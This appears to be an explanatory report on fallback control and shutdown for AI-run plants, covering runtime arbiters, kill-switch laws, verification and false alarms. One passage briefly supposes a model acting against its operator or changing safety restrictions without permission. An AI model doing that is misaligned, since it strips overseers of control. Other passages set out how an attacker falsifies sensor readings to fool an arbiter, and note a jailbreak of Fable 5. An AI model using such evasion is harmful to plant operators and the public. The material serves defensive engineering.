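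People can also provide such a check, for example by noticing that the server room is hot when they walk in. CISA suggests training staff to compare an AI system's output with other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

Deliberate falsification is harder to detect than a stuck sensor because an attacker can keep several readings consistent with one another. Simplex-style arbiters usually assume that measurements are exact, or that errors are random and occur at a known rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026 preprint) analyzes what happens when neither assumption holds, in a mobile phone network where a learned controller balances the load between radio cells. Many of the measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can buy and use to send false readings.

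### How many false readings an arbiter can tolerate

The basic result is that a room needs $2q + 1$ thermometers to withstand $q$ false readings. Suppose it has four, and an attacker may have falsified up to two. If two read 24 °C and two read 30 °C, either pair could be false, and no program can determine which, as with the missing flow sensor in the previous section. With a fifth thermometer, at least three readings would agree, and at least one of them must be correct.

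Al-Eryani extends this to plants in which each sensor shows only part of the state and the arbiter combines readings over time. The equations are

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k + a_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$ (in the network, the load on each radio cell), $u_k$ the commands, $w_k$ disturbances, $y_k$ the readings and $v_k$ measurement noise. The attacker chooses $a_k$ but can change at most $q$ of the readings. The plant is "$2q$-sparse observable" if the readings still determine the state no matter which $2q$ measurement channels are removed.

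The theorem states that an arbiter that intervenes only after the plant has left an agreed inner region can guarantee safety against $q$ falsified channels if and only if the plant is $2q$-sparse observable. The proof assumes no measurement noise, no delay, and a model able to push the plant in the direction that the attacker can hide. If the condition fails, the attacker can make a dangerous state produce the same readings as a harmless one. As in the example with four thermometers, the attacker falsifies only half of the affected channels, and the accurate readings from the other half then look as if they were the falsified ones.

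An arbiter can stay safe without meeting the condition if it assumes the worst state that fits the readings. With four thermometers, it would act as if the room were at 30 °C. The price is that an attacker can now force the plant onto its fallback. Al-Eryani compared several arbiters in a simulation of six radio cells in a ring, where a load deviation above 1 means overload:

| How the arbiter decides | Largest deviation | When it takes control |
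|---|---|---|
| Accepts one matching state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits all readings as well as possible (least squares) | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the matching states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Assumes the worst matching state | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Does the same, but with a state several steps old | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The last row shows the effect of a delay. The arbiter needs several readings to estimate the plant's state, and the state changes while it collects them. Unless the arbiter projects its estimate forward to the present, it switches too late.

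With measurement noise of at most $\bar v$ over the observation window, assuming the worst still keeps the plant safe. To avoid unnecessary switches as well, the plant has to satisfy

$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau - \tau_0}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly a dangerous change still shows after the removal of the worst $2q$ channels. The arbiter switches at a deviation of $\tau$, and the model should be able to work undisturbed up to $\tau_0$. In the simulated network, $\gamma$ was 0.913, $\tau$ was 0.30 and $\tau_0$ was 0.20, so the arbiter could tolerate noise up to about 0.046. With more noise, an attacker can make it interrupt a model that is working normally.

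The most useful remedy in the simulation was to add a few measurements that the attacker could not alter, such as counters inside the base stations. Two of these let the arbiter withstand one false handset channel, and three let it withstand false readings on all six, because the three counters determined the state on their own. In a calculation that did not yet treat the counters as out of the attacker's reach, two in neighbouring cells gave more protection than two on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that another network could reverse this result, so an owner has to calculate the positions for their own network.

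Having several AI agents check one another does not replace such a measurement. Al-Eryani simulated five agents that scored each other's trustworthiness by comparing messages. The scores identified an agent that was wrong. But when the attacker falsified the underlying readings consistently, every agent accurately reported the false readings it received, no trust score fell below 0.48 on a scale up to 1, and the network still became overloaded.

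An attacker can also disrupt the system without falsifying anything, by using real handsets to create load. The arbiter then receives accurate data and switches correctly, and the outcome depends on how well the fallback handles the load. In the simulation, the fallback handled two additional sessions per period but not five.

### How far this carries to other plants

The theorem applies to any plant that the linear equations describe well, including a cooling plant near its normal operating point. It is less reliable where valves reach their limits or equipment switches on and off. The evidence is proofs and simulations by a single author, most of them on the six-cell ring, and the work includes no test of the attack on a real network. The numbers of tolerable false channels are therefore specific to that example, as Al-Eryani stresses.

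Two of the assumptions favour the simulated attacker, which knows the plant's equations exactly and doesn't have to keep performance figures looking normal. With a 1 percent error in those equations, the attack became detectable in 92 percent of trials. The assumption that the attacker always falsifies the same channels favours the defender, because an attacker that changes channels over time can defeat some plants that pass the test.

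Owners who try the calculation on their own plant will usually have to estimate the equations from data, which can produce false confidence. In one test, using a model fitted to 400 samples, the network appeared able to withstand three false channels when the true number was one. Tiny errors in the fit made some hidden changes look slightly visible. Counting a change as visible only if $\gamma$ exceeded 0.001 gave the correct number.

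An owner also has to consider how many instruments an attacker could reach at once. If fifty thermometers report through one gateway, whoever controls the gateway can falsify all fifty readings. One hard-wired thermometer that no networked computer can write to may therefore protect the arbiter better than a dozen more sensors on the same gateway. If the recorder also stores the hard-wired thermometer's readings, investigators can later find when the others became false.

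## Who may order the shutdown, and what the rules require

A good record also shows who took the model off the plant. This can be the operator, an automatic monitor (such as the arbiter), the vendor that runs the model, or a government that orders the vendor to do it. The vendor and the government may act without the plant readings that the operator and the monitor use.

### What each party knows

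| Party | What it usually does | What it knows about the plant | Warning the plant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Withdraws the model's authority at a switch | Readings, alarms and maintenance in progress | As much as the operator chooses |
| Automatic monitor | Uses the fallback's command in the next cycle | The measurements it receives | None |
| Vendor | Closes an account or stops running a model | Often only the requests that reach its servers | Whatever the contract provides, possibly none |
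| Government | Orders the vendor to restrict or stop a model | Possibly not even that the plant exists | Whatever the vendor can pass on |

Suppose a model runs the cooling plant on one chiller, and conventional control would need two. An operator who distrusts the model can start the second chiller, wait three minutes for cold water and then switch the model off. The vendor can't do this because it sees only an account that sends temperatures and receives numbers.

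The plant therefore has to treat a vendor's shutdown like a crash at the worst possible moment, and an arbiter that keeps the plant in the recoverable set handles both. But a vendor's shutdown can last much longer than a crash, so the fallback may have to run the plant for weeks. The shutdown can also affect every plant that uses the model at once. If they all rely on one service company to help with the changeover, that company will face a rush of calls like the one Waymo's remote staff faced during the San Francisco blackout.

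The plant operator on shift should be able to withdraw the model's authority without asking anyone. In a cooling plant, an unnecessary withdrawal mainly wastes energy, whereas waiting for a manager could use up the whole process safety time. Returning control to the model is less urgent, so the owner can reserve that decision for a named engineer.

### The Fable and Mythos suspension

The AI developer Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. The directive required the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive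 did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The Philippine news site Inquirer reported the worldwide suspension the next day in *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique exposing a few minor, known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process. It called the order a misunderstanding and gave no date for restoring access.

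Anthropic mentions no effect on physical plants, so the case is evidence of how abruptly a model can become unavailable, but not of damage to equipment. The reason for the order was also unrelated to how any particular customer used the models, and a factory in Ohio with only American staff would have lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls that check the nationality of AI users. Such controls might let a vendor keep serving some customers under a similar order, though a plant with a foreign national on staff could still lose access.

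Suppose a cooling plant had used Fable 5 through the internet to write its setpoints. From one cycle to the next, its requests would have started to fail. What happened then would have depended on the program that connects the model to the plant:

- If the program kept repeating the request, the last setpoint would have stayed in force, possibly for days.
- If it turned to another model automatically, the plant would have kept receiving new setpoints, because Anthropic's other models remained available. But a model that nobody had tested on that plant would have been choosing them.
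- If it stopped renewing the heartbeat, the arbiter would have transferred control to the Sequence of Operations.

Only the last response gives the plant a controller that engineers have prepared for it. Automatic substitution is common in office software, where a slightly different answer does little harm. A plant owner should disable automatic substitution, or have the arbiter reject commands from any model version the owner has not approved.

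Six months before the suspension, CISA and its partner agencies warned that businesses based abroad may have to follow directions from their governments that conflict with a customer's interests. The warning appeared in advice about data, but it applies equally to access. The US government is a foreign government to a European waterworks, which has no obvious way to challenge an order addressed to its vendor.

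### What the agencies advise

In the same guidance, from December 2025, the agencies make four recommendations about operating without the model.

They want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe mechanism that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. For a chiller plant, traditional automation is the obvious choice. Manual operation suits a process slow enough for a person to control, but CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills operators need to do this.

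The agencies also advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the model's output, but they give no figures. In the cooling plant, an owner might return to the rules if the arbiter overrides the model more than three times in a day, or if the plant uses more energy over a month under the model than it would under the rules. Checking the energy threshold requires running the plant under conventional control for some days for comparison. A conventional program should count the overrides and measure the energy, because a faulty model's assessment of its own performance may be wrong.

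Staff also need to know how to bypass or replace the model. The agencies want owners to put these procedures into their existing functional safety and incident response plans. A separate AI manual would be easy to overlook during a night shift. A useful page for the cooling plant would show where the switch is, which setpoints will apply afterwards, how to find tasks the model has scheduled, and who may put the model back in control.

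For AI features inside purchased equipment, the guidance recommends contracts that set out when those features can be disabled or enabled and give the operator control over both. Without control over enabling, a vendor's software update could turn a feature back on after the operator has switched it off. Owners should also ask whether the product can run on the premises or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. A local copy keeps working if the vendor closes its servers, although a government could still order the owner to stop using it.

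The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Luo and colleagues' model acted every five minutes, so a person who had to approve every action would face 288 decisions a day and would probably soon approve them without looking. Requiring approval only for unusual actions, such as switching off a chiller, would make better use of the operator's attention.

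The document imposes no requirements and states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". An owner can make parts of it binding on a vendor by writing them into the purchase contract, which is easier before the purchase than after.

### Montana's shutdown requirement

Montana came close to turning much of this advice into law. As introduced, Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), limited government restrictions on computing and included a shutdown requirement for critical infrastructure. The legislature kept the limits but replaced the shutdown requirement with what is now section 2-10-205 of state law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

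| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls all or part of a critical facility | Only those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one |
| Disabling the AI | The deployer must be able to end its control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Effects of a shutdown | The deployer must consider disruption to infrastructure, as appropriate | No requirement |
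| Running without the AI | A fallback mechanism and a plan to continue operations | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | The deployer must implement it, review it every year and test it | The deployer must develop it after deploying the system |

The original wording was also vague. It did not say how long a "reasonable amount of time" is, which for the server room described earlier could be no more than 12 minutes. "Human control" could mean a person operating the valves, though a conventional controller supervised by an operator would presumably have qualified. Even so, the bill would have required a deployer to show that the facility could keep operating without its model.

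The enacted policy has to be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI risk management framework. That framework recommends mechanisms for disengaging or deactivating AI systems that behave unexpectedly, so a deployer in Montana has to consider such mechanisms but does not have to adopt them. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

The narrower definition may exclude much of the AI in a plant. The act does not define a consequential decision, so it is unclear whether raising a chilled-water setpoint is one. The definition excludes systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", which could describe a soft sensor. It also excludes chat-style systems that give information or recommendations under an acceptable use policy, and this exclusion would cover many language models that advise operators.

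### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires that it be possible to stop AI systems it classes as high-risk, but not other AI systems. In infrastructure, the high-risk systems are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals describe such a component as one that protects people or the infrastructure but is not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A model that only optimises setpoints may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

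For high-risk systems, three articles bear on shutdown:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations afterwards. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so it does not tell a waterworks to log proposed and executed commands separately. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
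- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. In a furnace, that state depends on the fuel, the air and the oil pump, so the model's provider cannot supply it alone.
- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It adds that redundancy may achieve this and may include backup or fail-safe plans. A backup plan is thus one accepted means of compliance and not a duty in itself.

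The Act also requires the deployer, who is the operator's employer, to suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, and to inform the provider and the authority. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can order corrective action, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days. That would give an owner time to prepare the fallback, but the authority may set a shorter period.

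These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for infrastructure and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies earlier, from 20 January 2027, and regulates the physical equipment in more detail. It covers machines such as industrial robots and chillers but not ordinary road vehicles or aircraft. A machine must not become dangerous when its power supply or its communication network fails, or when either returns. A manufacturer whose machine takes commands from a model in the cloud therefore has to design for the loss of that model. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received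 a stop command, and an emergency stop, where the machine needs one, has to work in every operating mode.

The regulation adds rules for control systems whose behaviour evolves as they learn. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep that data for a year.

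The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless carriers in a warehouse, to have a supervisory function. A remote supervisor can use this function to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area where the machine works, directly or through cameras. Vendors and governments that switch off a cloud model face no comparable condition.

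None of these EU provisions requires a plant to keep running without its model. A robot that stops moving when it loses its model can comply fully. Hospitals, waterworks and grid operators often have duties under other laws to maintain their services, and those duties apply whether a model or a conventional controller computes the setpoints.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main US proposal to let the government order a shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security would give the order, and the company that operates the model would carry it out.

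The bill covers an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A factory that only uses such a model has no duties under the bill, and the bill does not cover a small model trained for one cooling plant.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model computing, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It must also consider a graduated response, which could begin by slowing the model or disabling one capability. One of the listed measures moves operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. These two options are very different for a plant,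 because an earlier version is still a trained model that may share the fault and may never have controlled that plant.

The US House of Representatives bill requires infrastructure to be considered in this rule-making, but does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders. An emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Before issuing one, the department must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but it need not consult plant owners or the agencies that regulate them. The company must then notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice before the model stops. It must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry, but preserving the plant's own records is left to the owner.

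An appeal would come too late to keep a plant's model running. The company that receives the order has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't respond, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to that company, so a plant owner who depends on the model cannot appeal.

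An incident at one plant could also lead to a shutdown at others. The events that allow an order include a model acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure, or changing operational rules or safety restrictions without permission. If a model did either at one waterworks, the department could order its vendor to stop it everywhere, including at plants where it was working well. The department could instead suspend a single account, and the proportionality requirement favours this narrower order where it is enough. But if the fault is in the model itself, every plant that uses it may be affected, and a general shutdown may be justified.

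The bill has not become law. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In October, Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie also spoke in favour of requiring kill switches, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take office on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and someone would have to reintroduce it.

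### The AI Emergency Button Act

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the developer, not the government, would operate. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, but the bill could still go through the ordinary procedure.

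Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He was concerned about the burden of a broad mandate, but his example also raises the question of who should control the switch. A pharmacist can turn off a faulty prescription checker and check each prescription by hand. A developer that turns it off remotely does not know whether the pharmacy has enough staff to do that. As Kennedy described it, his proposal gives the developer a switch but does not mention one for the user.

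Neither federal proposal would require a plant to keep running after its model stops. The Kill Switch Act comes closer, because the department would have to consider backup systems when writing its rules. Public purchasing may produce requirements sooner. On 23 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered the state to develop safeguards for buying AI, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. If Oregon requires a kill switch for equipment that runs public buildings or waterworks, its contracts could also specify who operates the switch and what takes over.

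## What the separation costs, and when it is worth it

These laws and bills mostly leave it to owners whether a plant can run without its model, so owners have to judge whether the separation is worth its price. They pay for a second controller, an arbiter, extra instruments and regular tests, and they give up some of the model's performance. The case for paying has five premises:

1. Engineers cannot verify the model well enough to let it control the plant alone.
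2. They can verify a simpler controller.
3. The simpler controller is good enough to keep the plant safe.
4. The switch between the two is more reliable than the model.
5. The fallback still works when the plant needs it.

If engineers could verify the model, the plant would not need protection against the model's errors, but it would still need a fallback for when the model is unavailable, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were after the US order in June 2026.

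### Verifying the model

Engineers verify a model by proving that its output stays within limits for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Ordinary tests can miss rare failures. Damare and colleagues' neural network never triggered a switch in 100 runs on the simulated microgrid. They then used an algorithm to search for small changes in the measurements that would mislead the network. It found five such cases from 100,000 starting states, and in all five the voltage left its safe range when the network worked alone.

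Proofs are still hard to get except for small networks and simple plants. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that neural network verification "remains an open problem" and that rounding in computer arithmetic can change the result for inputs very close to a limit. When *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on whole networks, the share of problems they solved fell below 10%. The test plants in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) include a simplified aircraft with six state variables, whereas Luo and colleagues' cooling model took 50 input values. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) extend their verification tool to video, but the tool offers a probabilistic guarantee where a full proof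 is intractable.

A drug-dosing network is the best counterexample. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, proved that a neural network dosing the antibiotic vancomycin would never push a simulated patient's blood above the toxic limit, however long the treatment lasted. Let $c$ be the concentration just before a dose, $f(c)$ the dose the network chooses, and $g$ the highest concentration that one unit of the drug can cause. The network has to satisfy

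$$c + g\,f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

This condition is linear in the dose, so an existing verifier can check it for the network. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. It extends the result to any number of doses, because the concentration peaks below the limit after each dose and the next dose therefore also starts from a permitted level.

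The guarantee does not ensure effective treatment, since a network that never gave any drug would also satisfy the condition while the infection got worse. The equations model the patient as a single well-mixed volume and assume the drug is swallowed, although hospitals normally infuse vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. The training data was also synthetic.

A conventional limiter could also enforce the same condition on an unverified network. Suppose the toxic limit is 20 mg/L, the patient is at 14 mg/L, and each 100 mg raises the level by at most 1.5 mg/L. The limiter then caps the dose at 400 mg. It protects the simulated patient from an overdose as well as the proof does, and it keeps doing so after somebody replaces the network.

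Verification is a realistic alternative to an arbiter when engineers can write the hazard as a simple inequality. They can't do this for a camera image, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Zheng and colleagues consider complete verification of realistic learned pipelines out of reach, and call full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote".

### Verifying the fallback

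A short program can still be hard to prove safe, because the proof has to cover the plant as well. The droop controller in Damare and colleagues' microgrid is little more than one line of arithmetic, yet its barrier certificate is a polynomial with 92 terms. The proof assumes that the battery either charges or discharges for the whole run, so it would stop applying to a real microgrid whenever the battery switched between the two. Damare and colleagues leave noise in the system for future work.

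Wrong equations for the plant would invalidate a proof about the simple controller, but they would also invalidate a proof about the neural network. Even without those equations, engineers can read every line of a simple controller and predict its output for a reading it has never received. For example, doubling the voltage error in the droop controller doubles the correction.

"Verified" should therefore mean verified under listed conditions. For example, if the proof assumes the battery stays in one mode, the arbiter has to detect when the mode changes.

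### Lost performance

Damare and colleagues' droop controller was slower and less precise than the neural network. With the microgrid cut off from the main grid, the settled voltage deviated by an average of 0.17 volts with the neural network and 0.58 volts with the droop controller. The larger deviation is still only about 0.1 percent of the voltage, far inside the 3 percent limit, so an owner could use the droop controller as a fallback for months.

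The separation also reduces performance while the model is in control. Jäger and colleagues point out that the freedom a Simplex arbiter can give the model depends on the size of the region engineers have certified for the fallback. Suppose a car's sensors see 50 metres ahead and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. If the fallback can brake at 5 m/s², the car can drive at about 77 km/h and still stop within that distance. If engineers can certify only 3 m/s², the limit is about 60 km/h, even when the fallback never brakes. Money spent on a better fallback, or on a better proof of the existing one, can therefore pay for itself by letting the model perform better.

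### Driving by camera

A robotaxi relies on trained models to locate lanes, kerbs and pedestrians, and no hand-written program does this comparably well. The fallback needs the same information. Zheng and colleagues describe a model that omits a pedestrian from its description of the scene. A planner working from that description can make no logical mistake and still hit the person.

The usual reply is that a fallback has to keep people safe, not finish the trip. Zheng and colleagues stress that the safe controller need not do everything the advanced one does. A lidar, for example, measures distances with laser pulses, and a short geometric program can use those distances to find anything that stands well above the road in the car's path. The program cannot tell a child from a cardboard box, but it can brake for both. It will also brake for steam and blowing rubbish. Uber had added the one-second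 pause involved in the Tempe crash because of false alarms like these.

Braking is enough only where a stopped car is safe. According to Tsai and Hariri, earlier work on runtime assurance for driving concentrates on immediate hazards such as collisions. The robotaxis that stood in the traffic lanes of Wuhan's ring road would have done fairly well if judged only on those hazards. To reach the kerb, a car needs a second perception system. That system would probably be another trained model, and the owner would have to show that the two systems fail in different conditions.

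For camera-based driving, a conventional fallback can reduce the speed of a crash but cannot replace the AI component. The operator can partly compensate by restricting where the car drives, for instance to streets where it can stop without blocking an ambulance.

### Plants that outgrow their fallback

A fallback that is adequate when installed can become inadequate without anyone changing it. Suppose a data centre's cooling uses 1,000 kW under the model and 1,150 kW under conventional rules, and the electrical supply to the cooling plant can deliver 1,200 kW, enough for either. The owner then adds 10 percent more servers. If cooling power grows in proportion, cooling needs 1,100 kW under the model and 1,265 kW under the rules. The fallback now needs more power than the supply can deliver, but nothing on the operators' screens shows this while the model is running.

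To keep the fallback adequate, an owner has to limit growth to about 4 percent, although the model alone could support 20 percent. This lost growth is often the largest cost of separation, and equipment budgets don't include it. The owner can instead plan to shed load. At 20 percent growth, the rules would need 1,380 kW and could carry 87 percent of the servers, so somebody has to decide beforehand which 13 percent to switch off, and the shutdown has to finish within the process safety time.

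Aircraft designers deliberately accepted this kind of dependence in the 1970s, when they made the F-16 fighter unstable in pitch so that it could manoeuvre better. No pilot could fly it without its flight-control computer, so they gave that computer four parallel channels. The computer was conventional automation, which engineers could analyse in a way they cannot yet analyse a large model. An owner who redesigns a plant around a trained model takes on the same dependence with weaker evidence that the system is reliable.

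### False alarms

If an arbiter checks the model once a second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly detecting a danger, the 86,400 checks a day will cause a needless handover about every 12 days, or 32 times a year. At ten checks a second, this will happen about six times a week.

The effect of these handovers depends on the system. If each one puts a cooling plant on its conventional rules for an hour, and the plant uses 15 percent more energy during that hour, the annual energy bill rises by about 0.05 percent. In a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day, the same error rate causes 36 needless stops a day.

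Needless handovers can also outnumber justified ones. If the model makes a dangerous error once in five years, the cooling plant has about 160 false alarms for each real one. After a hundred false alarms, somebody is likely to switch the arbiter off. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime, and it advises owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones.

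There is also a chance that a handover itself causes harm. Let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous model errors a year, $m$ the chance that the arbiter misses one, $F$ the number of needless handovers a year and $h$ the chance that a handover causes an accident. If every missed error causes an accident, and justified handovers are too rare to matter, the number of accidents a year is about

$$r = \lambda m + F h$$

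With no arbiter, $r$ equals $\lambda$, which is 0.2 a year in this example. Suppose the arbiter misses one danger in 100. If one handover in 1,000 goes wrong, $r$ is 0.002 + 0.032 = 0.034, or one accident in about 30 years. If one handover in 100 goes wrong, $r$ is 0.002 + 0.32 = 0.322, or one accident in about three years, which is worse than having no arbiter.

The fourth premise is therefore too simple. An arbiter that makes far fewer mistakes than the model can still reduce safety if handovers are risky and false alarms are common. The owner needs to estimate both the handover risk and the false-alarm rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million would require running the arbiter for about 35 days without a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues add that a switching threshold based on tests is evidence about how the system behaves, not a formal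 guarantee.

### Voting between monitors

A plant can reduce its errors by using several monitors. In one-out-of-two voting, the arbiter switches to the fallback if either of two monitors detects a danger. In two-out-of-three voting, it switches if at least two of three do. If each monitor misses a danger with probability $p$ and raises a false alarm with probability $q$ per check, and their errors are independent, then:

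| Voting | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a false alarm per check |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | $p^2$ | About $2q$ |
| Two out of three | About $3p^2$ | About $3q^2$ |

One-out-of-two voting is slightly better at catching dangers but doubles the false alarms. Two-out-of-three voting improves both. The advantage shrinks when monitors share causes of error, as the common-cause formula would predict. With $p$ at one in 100, $q$ at one in a million, and a check every second:

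| Monitors | Missed dangers, independent errors | Needless handovers, independent errors | Missed dangers, a tenth of errors shared | Needless handovers, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | Every 12 days | 1 in 100 | Every 12 days |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | Every 6 days | 1.1 in 1,000 | Every 6 days |
| Two out of three | 3 in 10,000 | Every 10,000 years | 1.2 in 1,000 | Every 116 days |

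The 10,000-year figure is unrealistic because real monitors always share some sources of error, but 116 days is still a large gain. In the plant where one handover in 100 goes wrong, two-out-of-three voting reduces accidents from one every three years to about one every 30, even with these shared errors.

A third monitor is worth buying where a needless handover is dangerous or expensive, as in a vehicle or a chemical reactor. In a cooling plant with a good fallback, one-out-of-two voting is usually enough.

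### The switch as a target

Every added part also gives an attacker another target. CISA warns that integrating AI makes operational technology more complex and can create new attack surfaces, and an arbiter adds to both. An intruder who controls the arbiter can block a necessary handover or trigger an unnecessary one.

Voting does not protect against an intruder who can change all the monitors at once. The Triconex safety controllers that intruders reprogrammed in Saudi Arabia in 2017 each contain three processors that vote two out of three. But all three receive their program from the same engineering workstation, so the intruders did not have to defeat the voting. The attack was discovered because the controllers shut the plant down, apparently due to a fault in the intruders' code.

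Without an arbiter, an intruder could attack the model, which usually has more network connections and far more code. A small arbiter with a physical key is easier to defend than the model. The separation makes security worse only if the arbiter is a large networked program, or if the fallback is so poor that an attacker could achieve their goal by forcing the plant onto it.

### Keeping the fallback ready

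How often a standby fallback should run depends on how quickly it develops hidden faults. If a change to the plant disables the fallback once every five years on average, running it once a year leaves a 10 percent chance that it is faulty when the plant needs it. Running it monthly lowers that chance to below 1 percent.

Running the fallback for one day a month costs little when it performs nearly as well as the model. For example, a cooling plant might use 5 GWh a year under the model and 15 percent more under the rule-based fallback. Twelve days a year on the fallback would then use an extra 25 MWh, which costs about $2,500 at 10 cents per kWh, while the model saves about $75,000 a year. The handover could go wrong on any run, but staff can choose a day with spare capacity and switch back to the model if they see a problem. Some runs should take place at high load, because a fallback that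 works in mild weather may fail in summer heat.

People are harder to keep ready than programs, and some of the best evidence on how manual skills erode comes from airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who rarely practised could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

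Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manually flown approach and found that recent practice mattered more than total flying experience. Both studies used simulators. Pilots also train far more often than most plant operators, so plant operators' skills may well fade faster.

If the same pattern holds in a control room, operators will remember how to open a valve but not when to start the second chiller. If they only watch the conventional program do everything on a scheduled day, the day would test the program but teach them little. On some of those days, they should choose the setpoints and decide which equipment to run and when, with the program ready to take over.

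Scheduled operation on the fallback alone does not suit every plant. An operator cannot make passengers ride in a robotaxi that uses only its emergency fallback. Instead, the fallback can compute in the background on every trip, with its commands recorded but not used, and the operator can test actual takeovers on a closed track. These checks show whether the fallback would have produced sensible commands, but they give much weaker evidence about rare situations in traffic.

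### Many sites reverting at once

A fallback that is safe for one site can cause trouble when thousands of sites use it at once. Power grids are especially sensitive to this because they have to match supply and demand continuously.

The best-documented case involves data centres as grid customers. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* summarises a review by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line. The line's automatic equipment tried to reconnect it several times, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. The data centres' own protection systems, not the utilities, disconnected this load to spare computers and cooling equipment from the voltage dips.

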